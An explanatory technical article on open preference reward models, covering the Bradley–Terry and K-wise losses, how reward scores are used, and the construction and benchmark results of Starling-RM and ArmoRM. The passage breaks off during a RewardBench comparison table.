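# Open Preference Reward Models: How ArmoRM, Starling-RM and Their Successors Are Built, Tested and Reused

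## What a reward model is and how its score is used

A reward model is a language model retrained to grade answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Given two answers, a good reward model gives the higher score to the one that people would prefer, or that an AI rater would prefer if an AI did the rating. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers, to train other language models and to sort training data. Several research groups and companies have published reward models that anyone can download. The best known include Starling-RM, ArmoRM, NVIDIA's Nemotron reward models and the Skywork-Reward series.

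Some tasks don't need a learned grader. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards that a simple program can compute by rule. The program runs unit tests on code, or compares the last line of a mathematics solution with the known answer, and returns pass or fail. A program can also check an instruction such as "answer without the letter u". But a rule needs a reference answer or an exact specification, and it usually checks only the finished result, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. For tasks that no rule can check, such as striking the right tone in a condolence letter, developers still have to learn the reward from judgements, and comparisons are the easiest judgements to collect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still easily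 say which of two answers is better.

### From language model to reward model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

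The developer starts from a pretrained language model, the backbone. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an internal state at each one, which is a long list of numbers. Its final layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, the developer removes this final layer and puts a much smaller one, the reward head, in its place. The head multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

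$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $r$ the score. If the state has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters, compared with billions in the backbone.

The model reads the prompt and the answer together as one text and produces a state at every token, so the developer has to decide where to attach the head. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual choice is the last real token, typically the marker that ends the text. These models read from left to right, so the state at any token can reflect only the text up to that point, and only the last state can reflect the whole answer.

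A reward model can be smaller than the policy, the model whose answers it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

Other graders keep the word-predicting layer. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. A generative reward model writes out a judgement before giving a score or verdict.

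### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair contains an order and no scores. To get from one to the other, most developers borrow an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so one writes $p = e^r$ and lets the network produce $r$. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer then becomes

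$$P = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair is $-\log P$, using the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the preference the rater actually expressed, and large when it gives a low one.

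Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 6.2 | 5.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
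| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of pairs to lower the loss. A pair's effect on the score difference is proportional to $1-P$, which is 0.27 in the first row and 0.73 in the last, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

It is not obvious that the Bradley–Terry model should work for scoring answers. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that it was made for matching players in games. A chess player meets many opponents, and the results determine a rating, but an answer in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison. A reward model gets around this by scoring answers from features they share, so a comparison between two answers also gives information about similar ones.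 How far this generalizes is an empirical question, and much of the testing of open reward models is about it.

The assumption also gives each answer a single strength, as if all raters were one rater with some noise. A single score therefore has to average over the fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreements about values that, as Zhao notes, also affect real labels.

### Why raw scores do not compare

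The second row of the table adds 5 to both scores in the first row, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Training on pairs teaches a reward model the differences between answers to one prompt but leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt undetermined. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ to the reward $r(x,y)$ for each answer $y$ shifts both scores equally. This amount cancels in every comparison, so the altered model has the same loss as the original and orders every pair the same way.

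Two reward models can agree on every comparison even if one gives an answer 3 and the other gives the same answer −12. A score is also not a probability that the answer is good, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises anyone who needs a probability to add a separate calibration step. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. This gives the model a conventional zero point, but it shifts the scores for every prompt by the same amount, so scores for different prompts are no more comparable than before. Some developers instead train on absolute ratings, penalizing the squared difference between score and rating. That loss does determine the level of the scores, at least for prompts like those in the training data.

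*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much reward model scores vary between prompts. It tested six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, on answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had rated answers for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in the human ratings of the same answers. The paper also tested a fixed cut-off for each model, set to keep the top 30% of answers in one half of an older dataset, HelpSteer. These cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

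The average level of a reward model's scores on a prompt can carry some information. In HelpSteer, unlike HelpSteer2, human ratings differ from prompt to prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score there, estimated from separate answers, and then kept the top 30%, the selected answers got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops came from models trained only on pairs. Their loss function doesn't constrain the level, but they apparently still learn something about which prompts drew good answers. Although the training only justifies comparing scores within a prompt, comparing them across prompts may still be useful, but it needs checking against human labels on the data at hand.

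### Four uses of the score

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. No model's parameters change, but the policy has to generate N times as much text. The overall level of the scores is undetermined, but this doesn't affect which answer is chosen because all the comparisons fall within one prompt.

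A developer can instead change the policy itself, by reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, and that later work on open reward models often uses too, is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

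The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how strong the penalty is.

The penalty is there because the reward model has learned only from answers like those in its training pairs. A policy that moves far from them can produce bad answers that score highly. Pushing the score up past the point where real quality stops rising is known as overoptimization. The formula's ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores one point above an equally likely rival becomes 2.7 times as likely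 as that rival. With $\beta = 0.05$, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses in its main PPO experiments, the factor is about 485 million. Actual training runs are finite and may not get near that ideal, but a small error in the score can still cause a large change in behaviour.

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change this ideal solution, since the rescaling removes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved this while deriving a method that needs no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. This training makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting policy.

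The third use of reward models is labelling and filtering training data. They remain useful with DPO because a person or a model still has to pick the chosen answer in each pair. A developer can have a policy write several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. This produces a new preference pair without a human rater. Alternatively, the developer can keep only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and train on that, a procedure called rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

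Filtering a whole dataset by score is riskier because it means comparing answers to different prompts, but it can still beat picking at random. In the HelpSteer experiment, the 30% of answers with the highest raw scores had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model. A random selection would have averaged 2.83 and a perfect one 3.73. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared models fine-tuned on data filtered by raw scores and by adjusted scores, and found no detectable difference in performance.

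Finally, the score can serve as a cheap substitute for human evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues trained their first-stage model, which imitated human-written answers, for 16 passes over the data. Its prediction loss on held-out text, the usual measure, got worse after the first pass, but the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving, so they used the scores to choose which version to keep. They also used the scores to choose the text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, after two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best candidate. This kind of evaluation becomes circular once a policy has trained against the same reward model, because the training is meant to raise the score.

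### Pairwise accuracy, and what "open" means

The standard test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs outside its training data in which it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%, or 25% on some newer tests that compare one good answer with three bad ones. The size of the gap between scores does not matter, so a pair scored 1.2 and 0.2 counts the same as one scored 0.21 and 0.20.

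Reward models rarely predict human preferences with close to 100% accuracy, and they should not be expected to, because people often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

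A reward model's accuracy can exceed the 72.6% agreement between contractors, although that figure is sometimes read as a ceiling. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random contractor more often than two random contractors agree with each other, unless all the disagreement came from pairs where opinion is evenly split. If contractors judge independently, such a model could score anywhere from about 73% to 84%. An accuracy in the seventies can therefore mean that a reward model is nearly as good as the labels permit, or that it still has room to improve.

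How much more an outsider can find out depends on what the makers have released. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight reward model, and so measure its accuracy on new preference pairs. An open-data model also comes with the preference pairs or ratings it was trained on, so outsiders can retrain it on a different backbone, see who the raters were, and look for contamination, meaning test questions or close variants that ended up in the training set and inflated its test results.

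Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked the documentation of 16 downloadable reward models to see whether each had been trained on HelpSteer2, a popular public dataset. Four had been trained on it and one had not. They could not tell from the documentation whether the other eleven had, seven of which were different sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2.

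## Starling-RM: learning from GPT-4's rankings

In November 2023 a team at the University of California, Berkeley released Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and Nectar, the dataset used to train it. OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest chat models, ranked all the answers in Nectar, so the dataset contains no human rankings. The team also used the reward model to train a chat model, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, and called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A second reward model with 34 billion parameters followed. AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, but they make the results harder to interpret, because a reward model can score well by matching GPT-4's preferences even where they differ from people's.

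### The Nectar dataset

Nectar contains about 183,000 chat prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The answers came from several models, including GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, and the small open models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B. Each ranking of seven answers yields 21 pairs, or about 3.8 million pairs in total. That total overstates how much judgement went into Nectar, because GPT-4 ranked each set of answers only once. It made about 183,000 judgements, and one misplaced answer can make up to six pairs wrong.

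An AI judge that reads a list of answers may favour certain positions, regardless of what the answers say. GPT-4 favoured the first and second. If one model's answers had always come first, the reward model would have learned to score that model's style higher because of its position, not its quality.

According to *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024), the Nectar team's remedy was to have GPT-4 make comparisons in a random order. Devine adapted this for a new multilingual dataset. GPT-4 received the answers in shuffled order and was told to comment briefly on each one, in a second random order, before ranking them. The order of the comments matters because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Randomizing spreads the errors across the answering models, so that they act mostly as noise over thousands of prompts, but it doesn't make any single ranking more accurate.

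That noise can be large. Devine had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times for each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, changing only the random order of the answers. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers came top all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones came bottom all five times. Nectar's rankings may be more consistent because its prompts are all in English, but it has only one ranking per prompt, so there is no way to tell which rankings would stay the same if repeated. Devine then trained chat models on the new data, and the half with the most consistent rankings gave results as good as or better than the full set in five of the six languages tested.

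### Learning from a whole ranking

OpenAI had split its InstructGPT rankings into pairs and trained on those. The Starling team instead used a K-wise loss, which uses the full ranking of K answers at once. Two of the team's members had helped work out the theory earlier that year in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which compared the two methods.

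The K-wise loss rests on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all K answers, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and carries on until one is left. At each step the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its score. If $r_1$ is the score of the answer ranked first, $r_2$ of the one ranked second, and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

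$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

and the loss is $-\log P$, averaged over the prompts. With K = 2 this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss.

If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and are ranked in that order, the probability of picking the first answer is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.665. The probability of then picking the second over the third is $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or 0.731. The last answer is the only one left, so its factor is 1. The ranking has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.49, and a loss of 0.72.

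Splitting the same ranking gives three pairs. The model gives the two neighbouring pairs a probability of 0.731 each and the first-against-third pair a probability of 0.881. The product is 0.47, and the summed loss is 0.75. Both numbers are close to those for the unsplit ranking, but 0.47 isn't the probability of a ranking, because multiplying the three treats them as independent comparisons. Independent comparisons can form a circle, in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. With these scores, the two possible circles take up 13% of the probability, although no ranking can produce either. The double counting grows with K. A ranking of seven answers involves six choices, since the last place is whatever remains, while the split version counts 21 separate judgements.

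Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that both methods find the true scores given enough data, and that with very many rankings, the K-wise loss gives estimates that vary less around those scores. In simulations with 4 or 9 answers per ranking and 10 to 500 rankings, the K-wise estimates had the smaller error, and the gap was wider with 9 answers. Their error bound for limited data is worse for the K-wise loss, which they attribute to a loose proof.

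It is unclear how much Starling-RM gained from this. The theory assumes a rater whose choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, and GPT-4's bias toward the first two positions breaks that assumption. It also assumes that only the reward head is trained while the backbone stays fixed. Splitting the rankings into pairs has remained a normal way to use the data. For example, *RED* (2024), a project on token-level rewards, trained another reward model on pairs of Nectar answers with different ranks.

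### The 7B and 34B reward models

The 7B model started from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-RM-34B* that the larger one started from Yi-34B-Chat, a chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Their sample code omits the reward head's constant $b$, which would cancel in every comparison anyway. It also shortens texts longer than 2,048 tokens by cutting from the start, so a long conversation loses its early turns but keeps the answer to be scored.

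Nectar has no test set, so the team measured pairwise accuracy on three other datasets, using at most 1,000 prompts from each.

| Test | What should score higher | 7B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | The answer that won the user's vote | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers over incorrect ones, with the best answer at least level with other correct ones | 0.684 | 0.712 |
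| PKU Safe-RLHF | The safe answer, in pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 0.767 | 0.782 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When a prompt had more than two answers, the team averaged the accuracy over all possible pairs.

The Arena result matters most here because people cast the votes. The 7B model was trained only on GPT-4's rankings, yet it picked the response people preferred about three times in four, so GPT-4's rankings must often agree with Arena users' preferences. The 34B model did better on all three tests. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 0.78 has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so the 1.5-point gain on safety could be chance, while the 4.5-point gain on Arena votes probably is not. The gains can't be attributed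 to size alone, because the backbone also changed from Llama to Yi.

### A chat model trained and graded by GPT-4's standards

To make Starling-LM-7B-alpha, the team started from Openchat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, and trained it to raise the 7B reward model's scores. The training algorithm was advantage-induced policy alignment, an alternative to PPO. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, give these results before and after:

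| Benchmark | Openchat 3.5 | Starling-LM-7B-alpha | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.81 | 8.09 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval (% of wins against a reference model) | 88.51 | 91.99 | GPT-4 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 64.3 | 63.9 | Answer key |

In the team's comparison only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Anthropic's Claude 2 had 8.06.

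Those two gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote some of Nectar's answers, ranked all of them, and then graded the finished chat model. Suppose GPT-4 ranks answers with numbered lists higher, whether or not the lists help the reader. The reward model would learn to score lists highly, reinforcement learning would make the chat model write more of them, and GPT-4 would give it better marks on MT-Bench. The rise from 7.81 to 8.09 could come from better answers, from answers that better match GPT-4's preferences, or from both, and MT-Bench scores can't show how much each contributed.

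MMLU is outside this loop because it is a multiple-choice exam with fixed answers, and the MMLU score fell by 0.4 points. The Decoder quotes the team as saying that the training mainly improved style, in particular helpfulness and safety. Knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed level or got slightly worse. The gains may still be real, since an answer can become more useful without containing more knowledge. The reward model's accuracy on Arena votes is better evidence that people would like some of the change. But those votes were on answers written by other models, and a policy trained to raise the reward model's score may produce high-scoring answers unlike any of them.

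Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already constructed a problem with four possible actions in which always choosing the one with the highest learned score falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected reward, however many comparisons the learner sees. Lowering the scores of actions that rarely appear in the data closes this gap as data accumulates. They think the InstructGPT penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point serves a similar purpose.

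The Starling team called GPT-4's preferences the "gold reward model" of the experiment and suggested adding high-quality human data. On the 34B model's page, Zhu and colleagues warn that the model is likely "biased towards GPT-4's own preference, including longer responses and certain response format".

### Scores on later benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2024 include Starling-RM, and they give quite different impressions of it.

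On RewardBench, a set of pairs with human-verified labels, the 34B model scored 81.4 overall, fifth among the open models listed in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). It scored 96.9% on ordinary chat, 88.2% on safety and 88.5% on reasoning. On pairs built from XSTest, a set of prompts made to catch needless refusals, it favoured a refusal 97.4% of the time when the prompt called for one, and a real answer 93.6% of the time when the prompt merely sounded dangerous, so its safety score didn't come from preferring refusals everywhere. It was much weaker on pairs from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that models should refuse, where it favoured the refusal only 61.8% of the time.

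It did much worse on a category called Chat Hard, scoring 57.2%, and the 7B model scored 45.8%, worse than random guessing. Many pairs in this category set a plain answer to the actual prompt against a fluent answer to a slightly different one. In one group of 134 such pairs, both models chose correctly only 31.3% of the time. Both scored near or above 80% on the more natural comparisons in the same category. They seem to be better at recognizing what a good answer looks like than at judging whether it answers the question.

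The 34B model's best placing came on *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs with real users' prompts. It scored 0.712 overall, the highest of any model that outputs a score directly. Only GPT-4o (0.738) and Qwen2-72B-Instruct (0.723), general language models acting as judges, did better. But RMB's labels come from GPT-4 Turbo, which rated each answer on a five-point scale, and this gives an advantage to a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. When Zhou and colleagues had three people judge 200 sampled pairs, they agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness, so the labels reflect human preferences as well as any peculiar to GPT-4.

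The Starling reward models did less well at predicting human votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 newer comparisons from Chatbot Arena for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, a paper that shares three authors with Starling. Excluding ties, the 34B model agreed with voters 62.9% of the time and the 7B model 58.9%. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer scored 59.8%, higher than the 7B model. When voters had preferred the shorter answer, the 34B and 7B models agreed with them only 39.2% and 38.6% of the time, which fits the Starling team's own warning about length.

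These votes were a harder test than the team's 2023 tests. The answers came from 20 leading models, nearly all already trained on preferences, and almost half of the prompts were in languages other than English. Even GPT-4o as a judge agreed with the voters only 67.7% of the time. The 7B model's drop from 0.762 to 0.589 doesn't make the first figure wrong, but that figure is little evidence of how well the model chooses between strong modern answers. Frick and colleagues also trained chat models with nine reward models and let people vote on the results, but neither Starling model was among the nine.

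### Licence terms

Anyone can download the Starling weights and Nectar, but the terms of use are inconsistent. The page for the 34B model offers an Apache 2.0 licence on condition that nobody uses the dataset to compete with OpenAI. For the chat model, the same condition applies to the model itself. Apache 2.0 normally permits commercial use, but on both pages the team also describes the dataset, model and online demo as a research preview "intended for non-commercial use only".

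Both pages also refer users to OpenAI's terms for generated data and to the privacy practices of ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. The 34B model also falls under the Yi licence, and the chat model under LLaMA's. A developer could avoid the Yi licence by training a new reward model on Nectar from a different backbone, but OpenAI's terms would presumably still apply because GPT-4 produced the rankings.

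## ArmoRM: nineteen ratings combined according to the prompt

ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It predicts nineteen ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style, and combines them into one score using weights that depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it so that people could see how each rating contributes to the score. Starling-RM gives only a score, so anyone who suspects that it favours long answers has to test it to find out. ArmoRM came out in May 2024, and a paper, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), followed in June.

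The paper gives an example of why this might be useful. Suppose 40% of an answer's high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who can see that split knows the model has a length bias and could reset the weights so that only helpfulness counts.

### Why keep absolute ratings

Many preference pairs start out as ratings. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, GPT-4 rated each answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. To train a Bradley–Terry model on this data, developers compare the overall ratings of two answers, mark the higher one as chosen and discard the numbers. A pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, and the loss does not push the first pair's scores further apart than the second's. Wang and colleagues saw no justification for discarding this information. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models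 in RLHF*, adds that a good answer that narrowly loses to a better one gets the same "rejected" label as a terrible answer.

One advantage of pairs is that comparing two scores from the same rater cancels out any tendency to rate every answer generously. When several people label similar pairs, their labels can also indicate how far apart the answers are in quality, because raters disagree more when the answers are close. But a pair made from a single set of ratings has only one label, so it contains much less of this information.

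### The nineteen ratings and who gave them

ArmoRM's ratings come from eight public datasets with about 585,000 examples in total.

| Dataset | Examples | What the ratings cover | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | People |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 |
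| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety | People |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | AI judge |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | A single score | Not stated |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality | Not stated |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | A single score, named "judge_lm" | Not stated |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following, merged with UltraFeedback's | Not stated |

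Wang and colleagues don't say who rated Prometheus or the three Argilla datasets, although the name "judge_lm" suggests that a language model did. People are known to have rated only six of the nineteen objectives and about 11% of the examples. AI models rated at least half of the examples, so ArmoRM, like Starling-RM, learned largely from AI judgements.

HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, while BeaverTails only marks answers as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues converted all of these linearly to a range between 0 and 1, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Their sample code on the model's download page implies that a HelpSteer rating $r$ becomes $(r+0.5)/5$, so 0 becomes 0.1 and 4 becomes 0.9.

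Some objectives nearly duplicate each other. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, for instance, and HelpSteer's correctness is much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The team kept these separate because different judges had rated them under different instructions.

Most ratings are also missing, because each example has only the ratings from its own dataset. An answer from HelpSteer has five ratings and none for the other fourteen objectives. The team left these gaps unfilled, and the training loss for each answer skips any objective that has no rating.

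### Predicting the ratings

ArmoRM's backbone comes from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Bradley–Terry reward model that members of the same team had helped train from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept the backbone frozen, meaning that none of its parameters changed, and gave it a new head with nineteen outputs instead of one:

$$\hat r_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 19$$

Here $h$ is the backbone's state at the last token of the answer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and $w_i$ is the list of weights for objective $i$. The loss for an answer is the squared error, summed over the objectives that have a rating:

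$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}} (\hat r_i - r_i)^2$$

The whole head has 19 × 4,096, or 77,824, weights.

Because the backbone is frozen and the loss skips missing ratings, this amounts to nineteen separate linear regressions, each fitted only to its own objective's ratings. The weights for code complexity, for example, come entirely from coding answers in CodeUltraFeedback, but ArmoRM predicts a code complexity rating for every answer it scores, including answers without code.

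### Removing the correlation with verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most of the nineteen ratings rose with verbosity. They planned to combine the ratings with weights that could not be negative, so the final score would have favoured verbose answers too. They corrected each rating by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

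They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had zero correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of the verbosity rating. But they used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the answers instead of the sizes of the ratings. It has no such formula, so $\lambda_i$ has to be found by numerical search.

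Verbosity here is a prediction of how wordy HelpSteer's human raters would find the answer, not its word count. The correlation is zero only on average over UltraFeedback, and may return on other kinds of prompts. It may also return in the combined score, because scores that each have zero Spearman correlation with verbosity can still correlate with it when added together, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. If longer answers in UltraFeedback were often better because they contained more, the correction also removes some of the credit for that quality.

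### Choosing weights for each prompt

How much a rating should count depends on the prompt. Safety should count heavily when someone asks how to make a weapon, but hardly at all when they ask for help with algebra. A small neural network, called the gating network, takes the prompt as input and assigns each rating a weight. The team describes this as a mixture-of-experts approach, with the nineteen objectives as the experts.

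The gating network takes the backbone's state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. The backbone computes this state anyway while reading the prompt and answer, so no second pass is needed. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about 6.3 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the size of the backbone. It produces nineteen numbers $z_i$, and a softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

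$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i \, r_i'$$

Two answers to the same prompt get the same weights, so any difference between their scores comes from their ratings. Scores for different prompts use different weights, which is another reason to be careful about comparing them.

To train the gating network, Wang and colleagues went back to preference pairs. They froze the backbone and the rating head and used the Bradley–Terry loss with a learned multiplier $\beta$, which started at 100:

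$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta (R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The multiplier is needed because the ratings lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the gaps between scores are small. A gap of 0.02 would give the chosen answer a probability of only 0.505 without the multiplier, compared with 0.88 at $\beta = 100$.

The roughly one million pairs came from ten datasets: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback, SHP, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, Argilla-Capybara, Argilla-Math-Preferences, CodeUltraFeedback, PRM-Phase-2 and the Prometheus 2 preference collection. Training went through them about ten times. Several are the same rating datasets converted into pairs, so at this stage a 1-versus-5 gap counts the same as a 2-versus-3 gap. This matters less here because the pairs only determine how to weigh the ratings.

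Training the rating head and gating network took very little computing power. The team ran the data through the frozen backbone, saved the resulting states and used them to train both parts. They fitted the rating head on a CPU with standard regression software, and trained the gating network in under ten minutes on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. This doesn't include the computing needed to produce the saved states or train FsfairX.

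### A worked example

Suppose helpfulness and correctness are the only objectives besides verbosity. For some prompt, the gating network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4. The verbosity penalties $\lambda_i$ are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness. Answer A is long and answer B is shorter. All the numbers are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.75 |
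| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Score without penalty | 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = **0.76** | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = **0.75** |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.53 | 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.63 |
| Corrected correctness | 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.52 | 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.67 |
| Score with penalty | 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.52 = **0.526** | 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.67 = **0.646** |

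The verbosity penalty turns a narrow win for A into a clear win for B. The two penalties combine into a single coefficient on verbosity, −(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2), or −0.26. Answer A is 0.5 more verbose than B, so the penalty lowers its score by 0.13 relative to B's, but its weighted ratings are only 0.01 higher.

### The RewardBench comparison

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, where Starling-RM-34B had scored 81.4. The overall score gives full weight to four main categories and half weight to a group of older preference datasets, the "prior sets".

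| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
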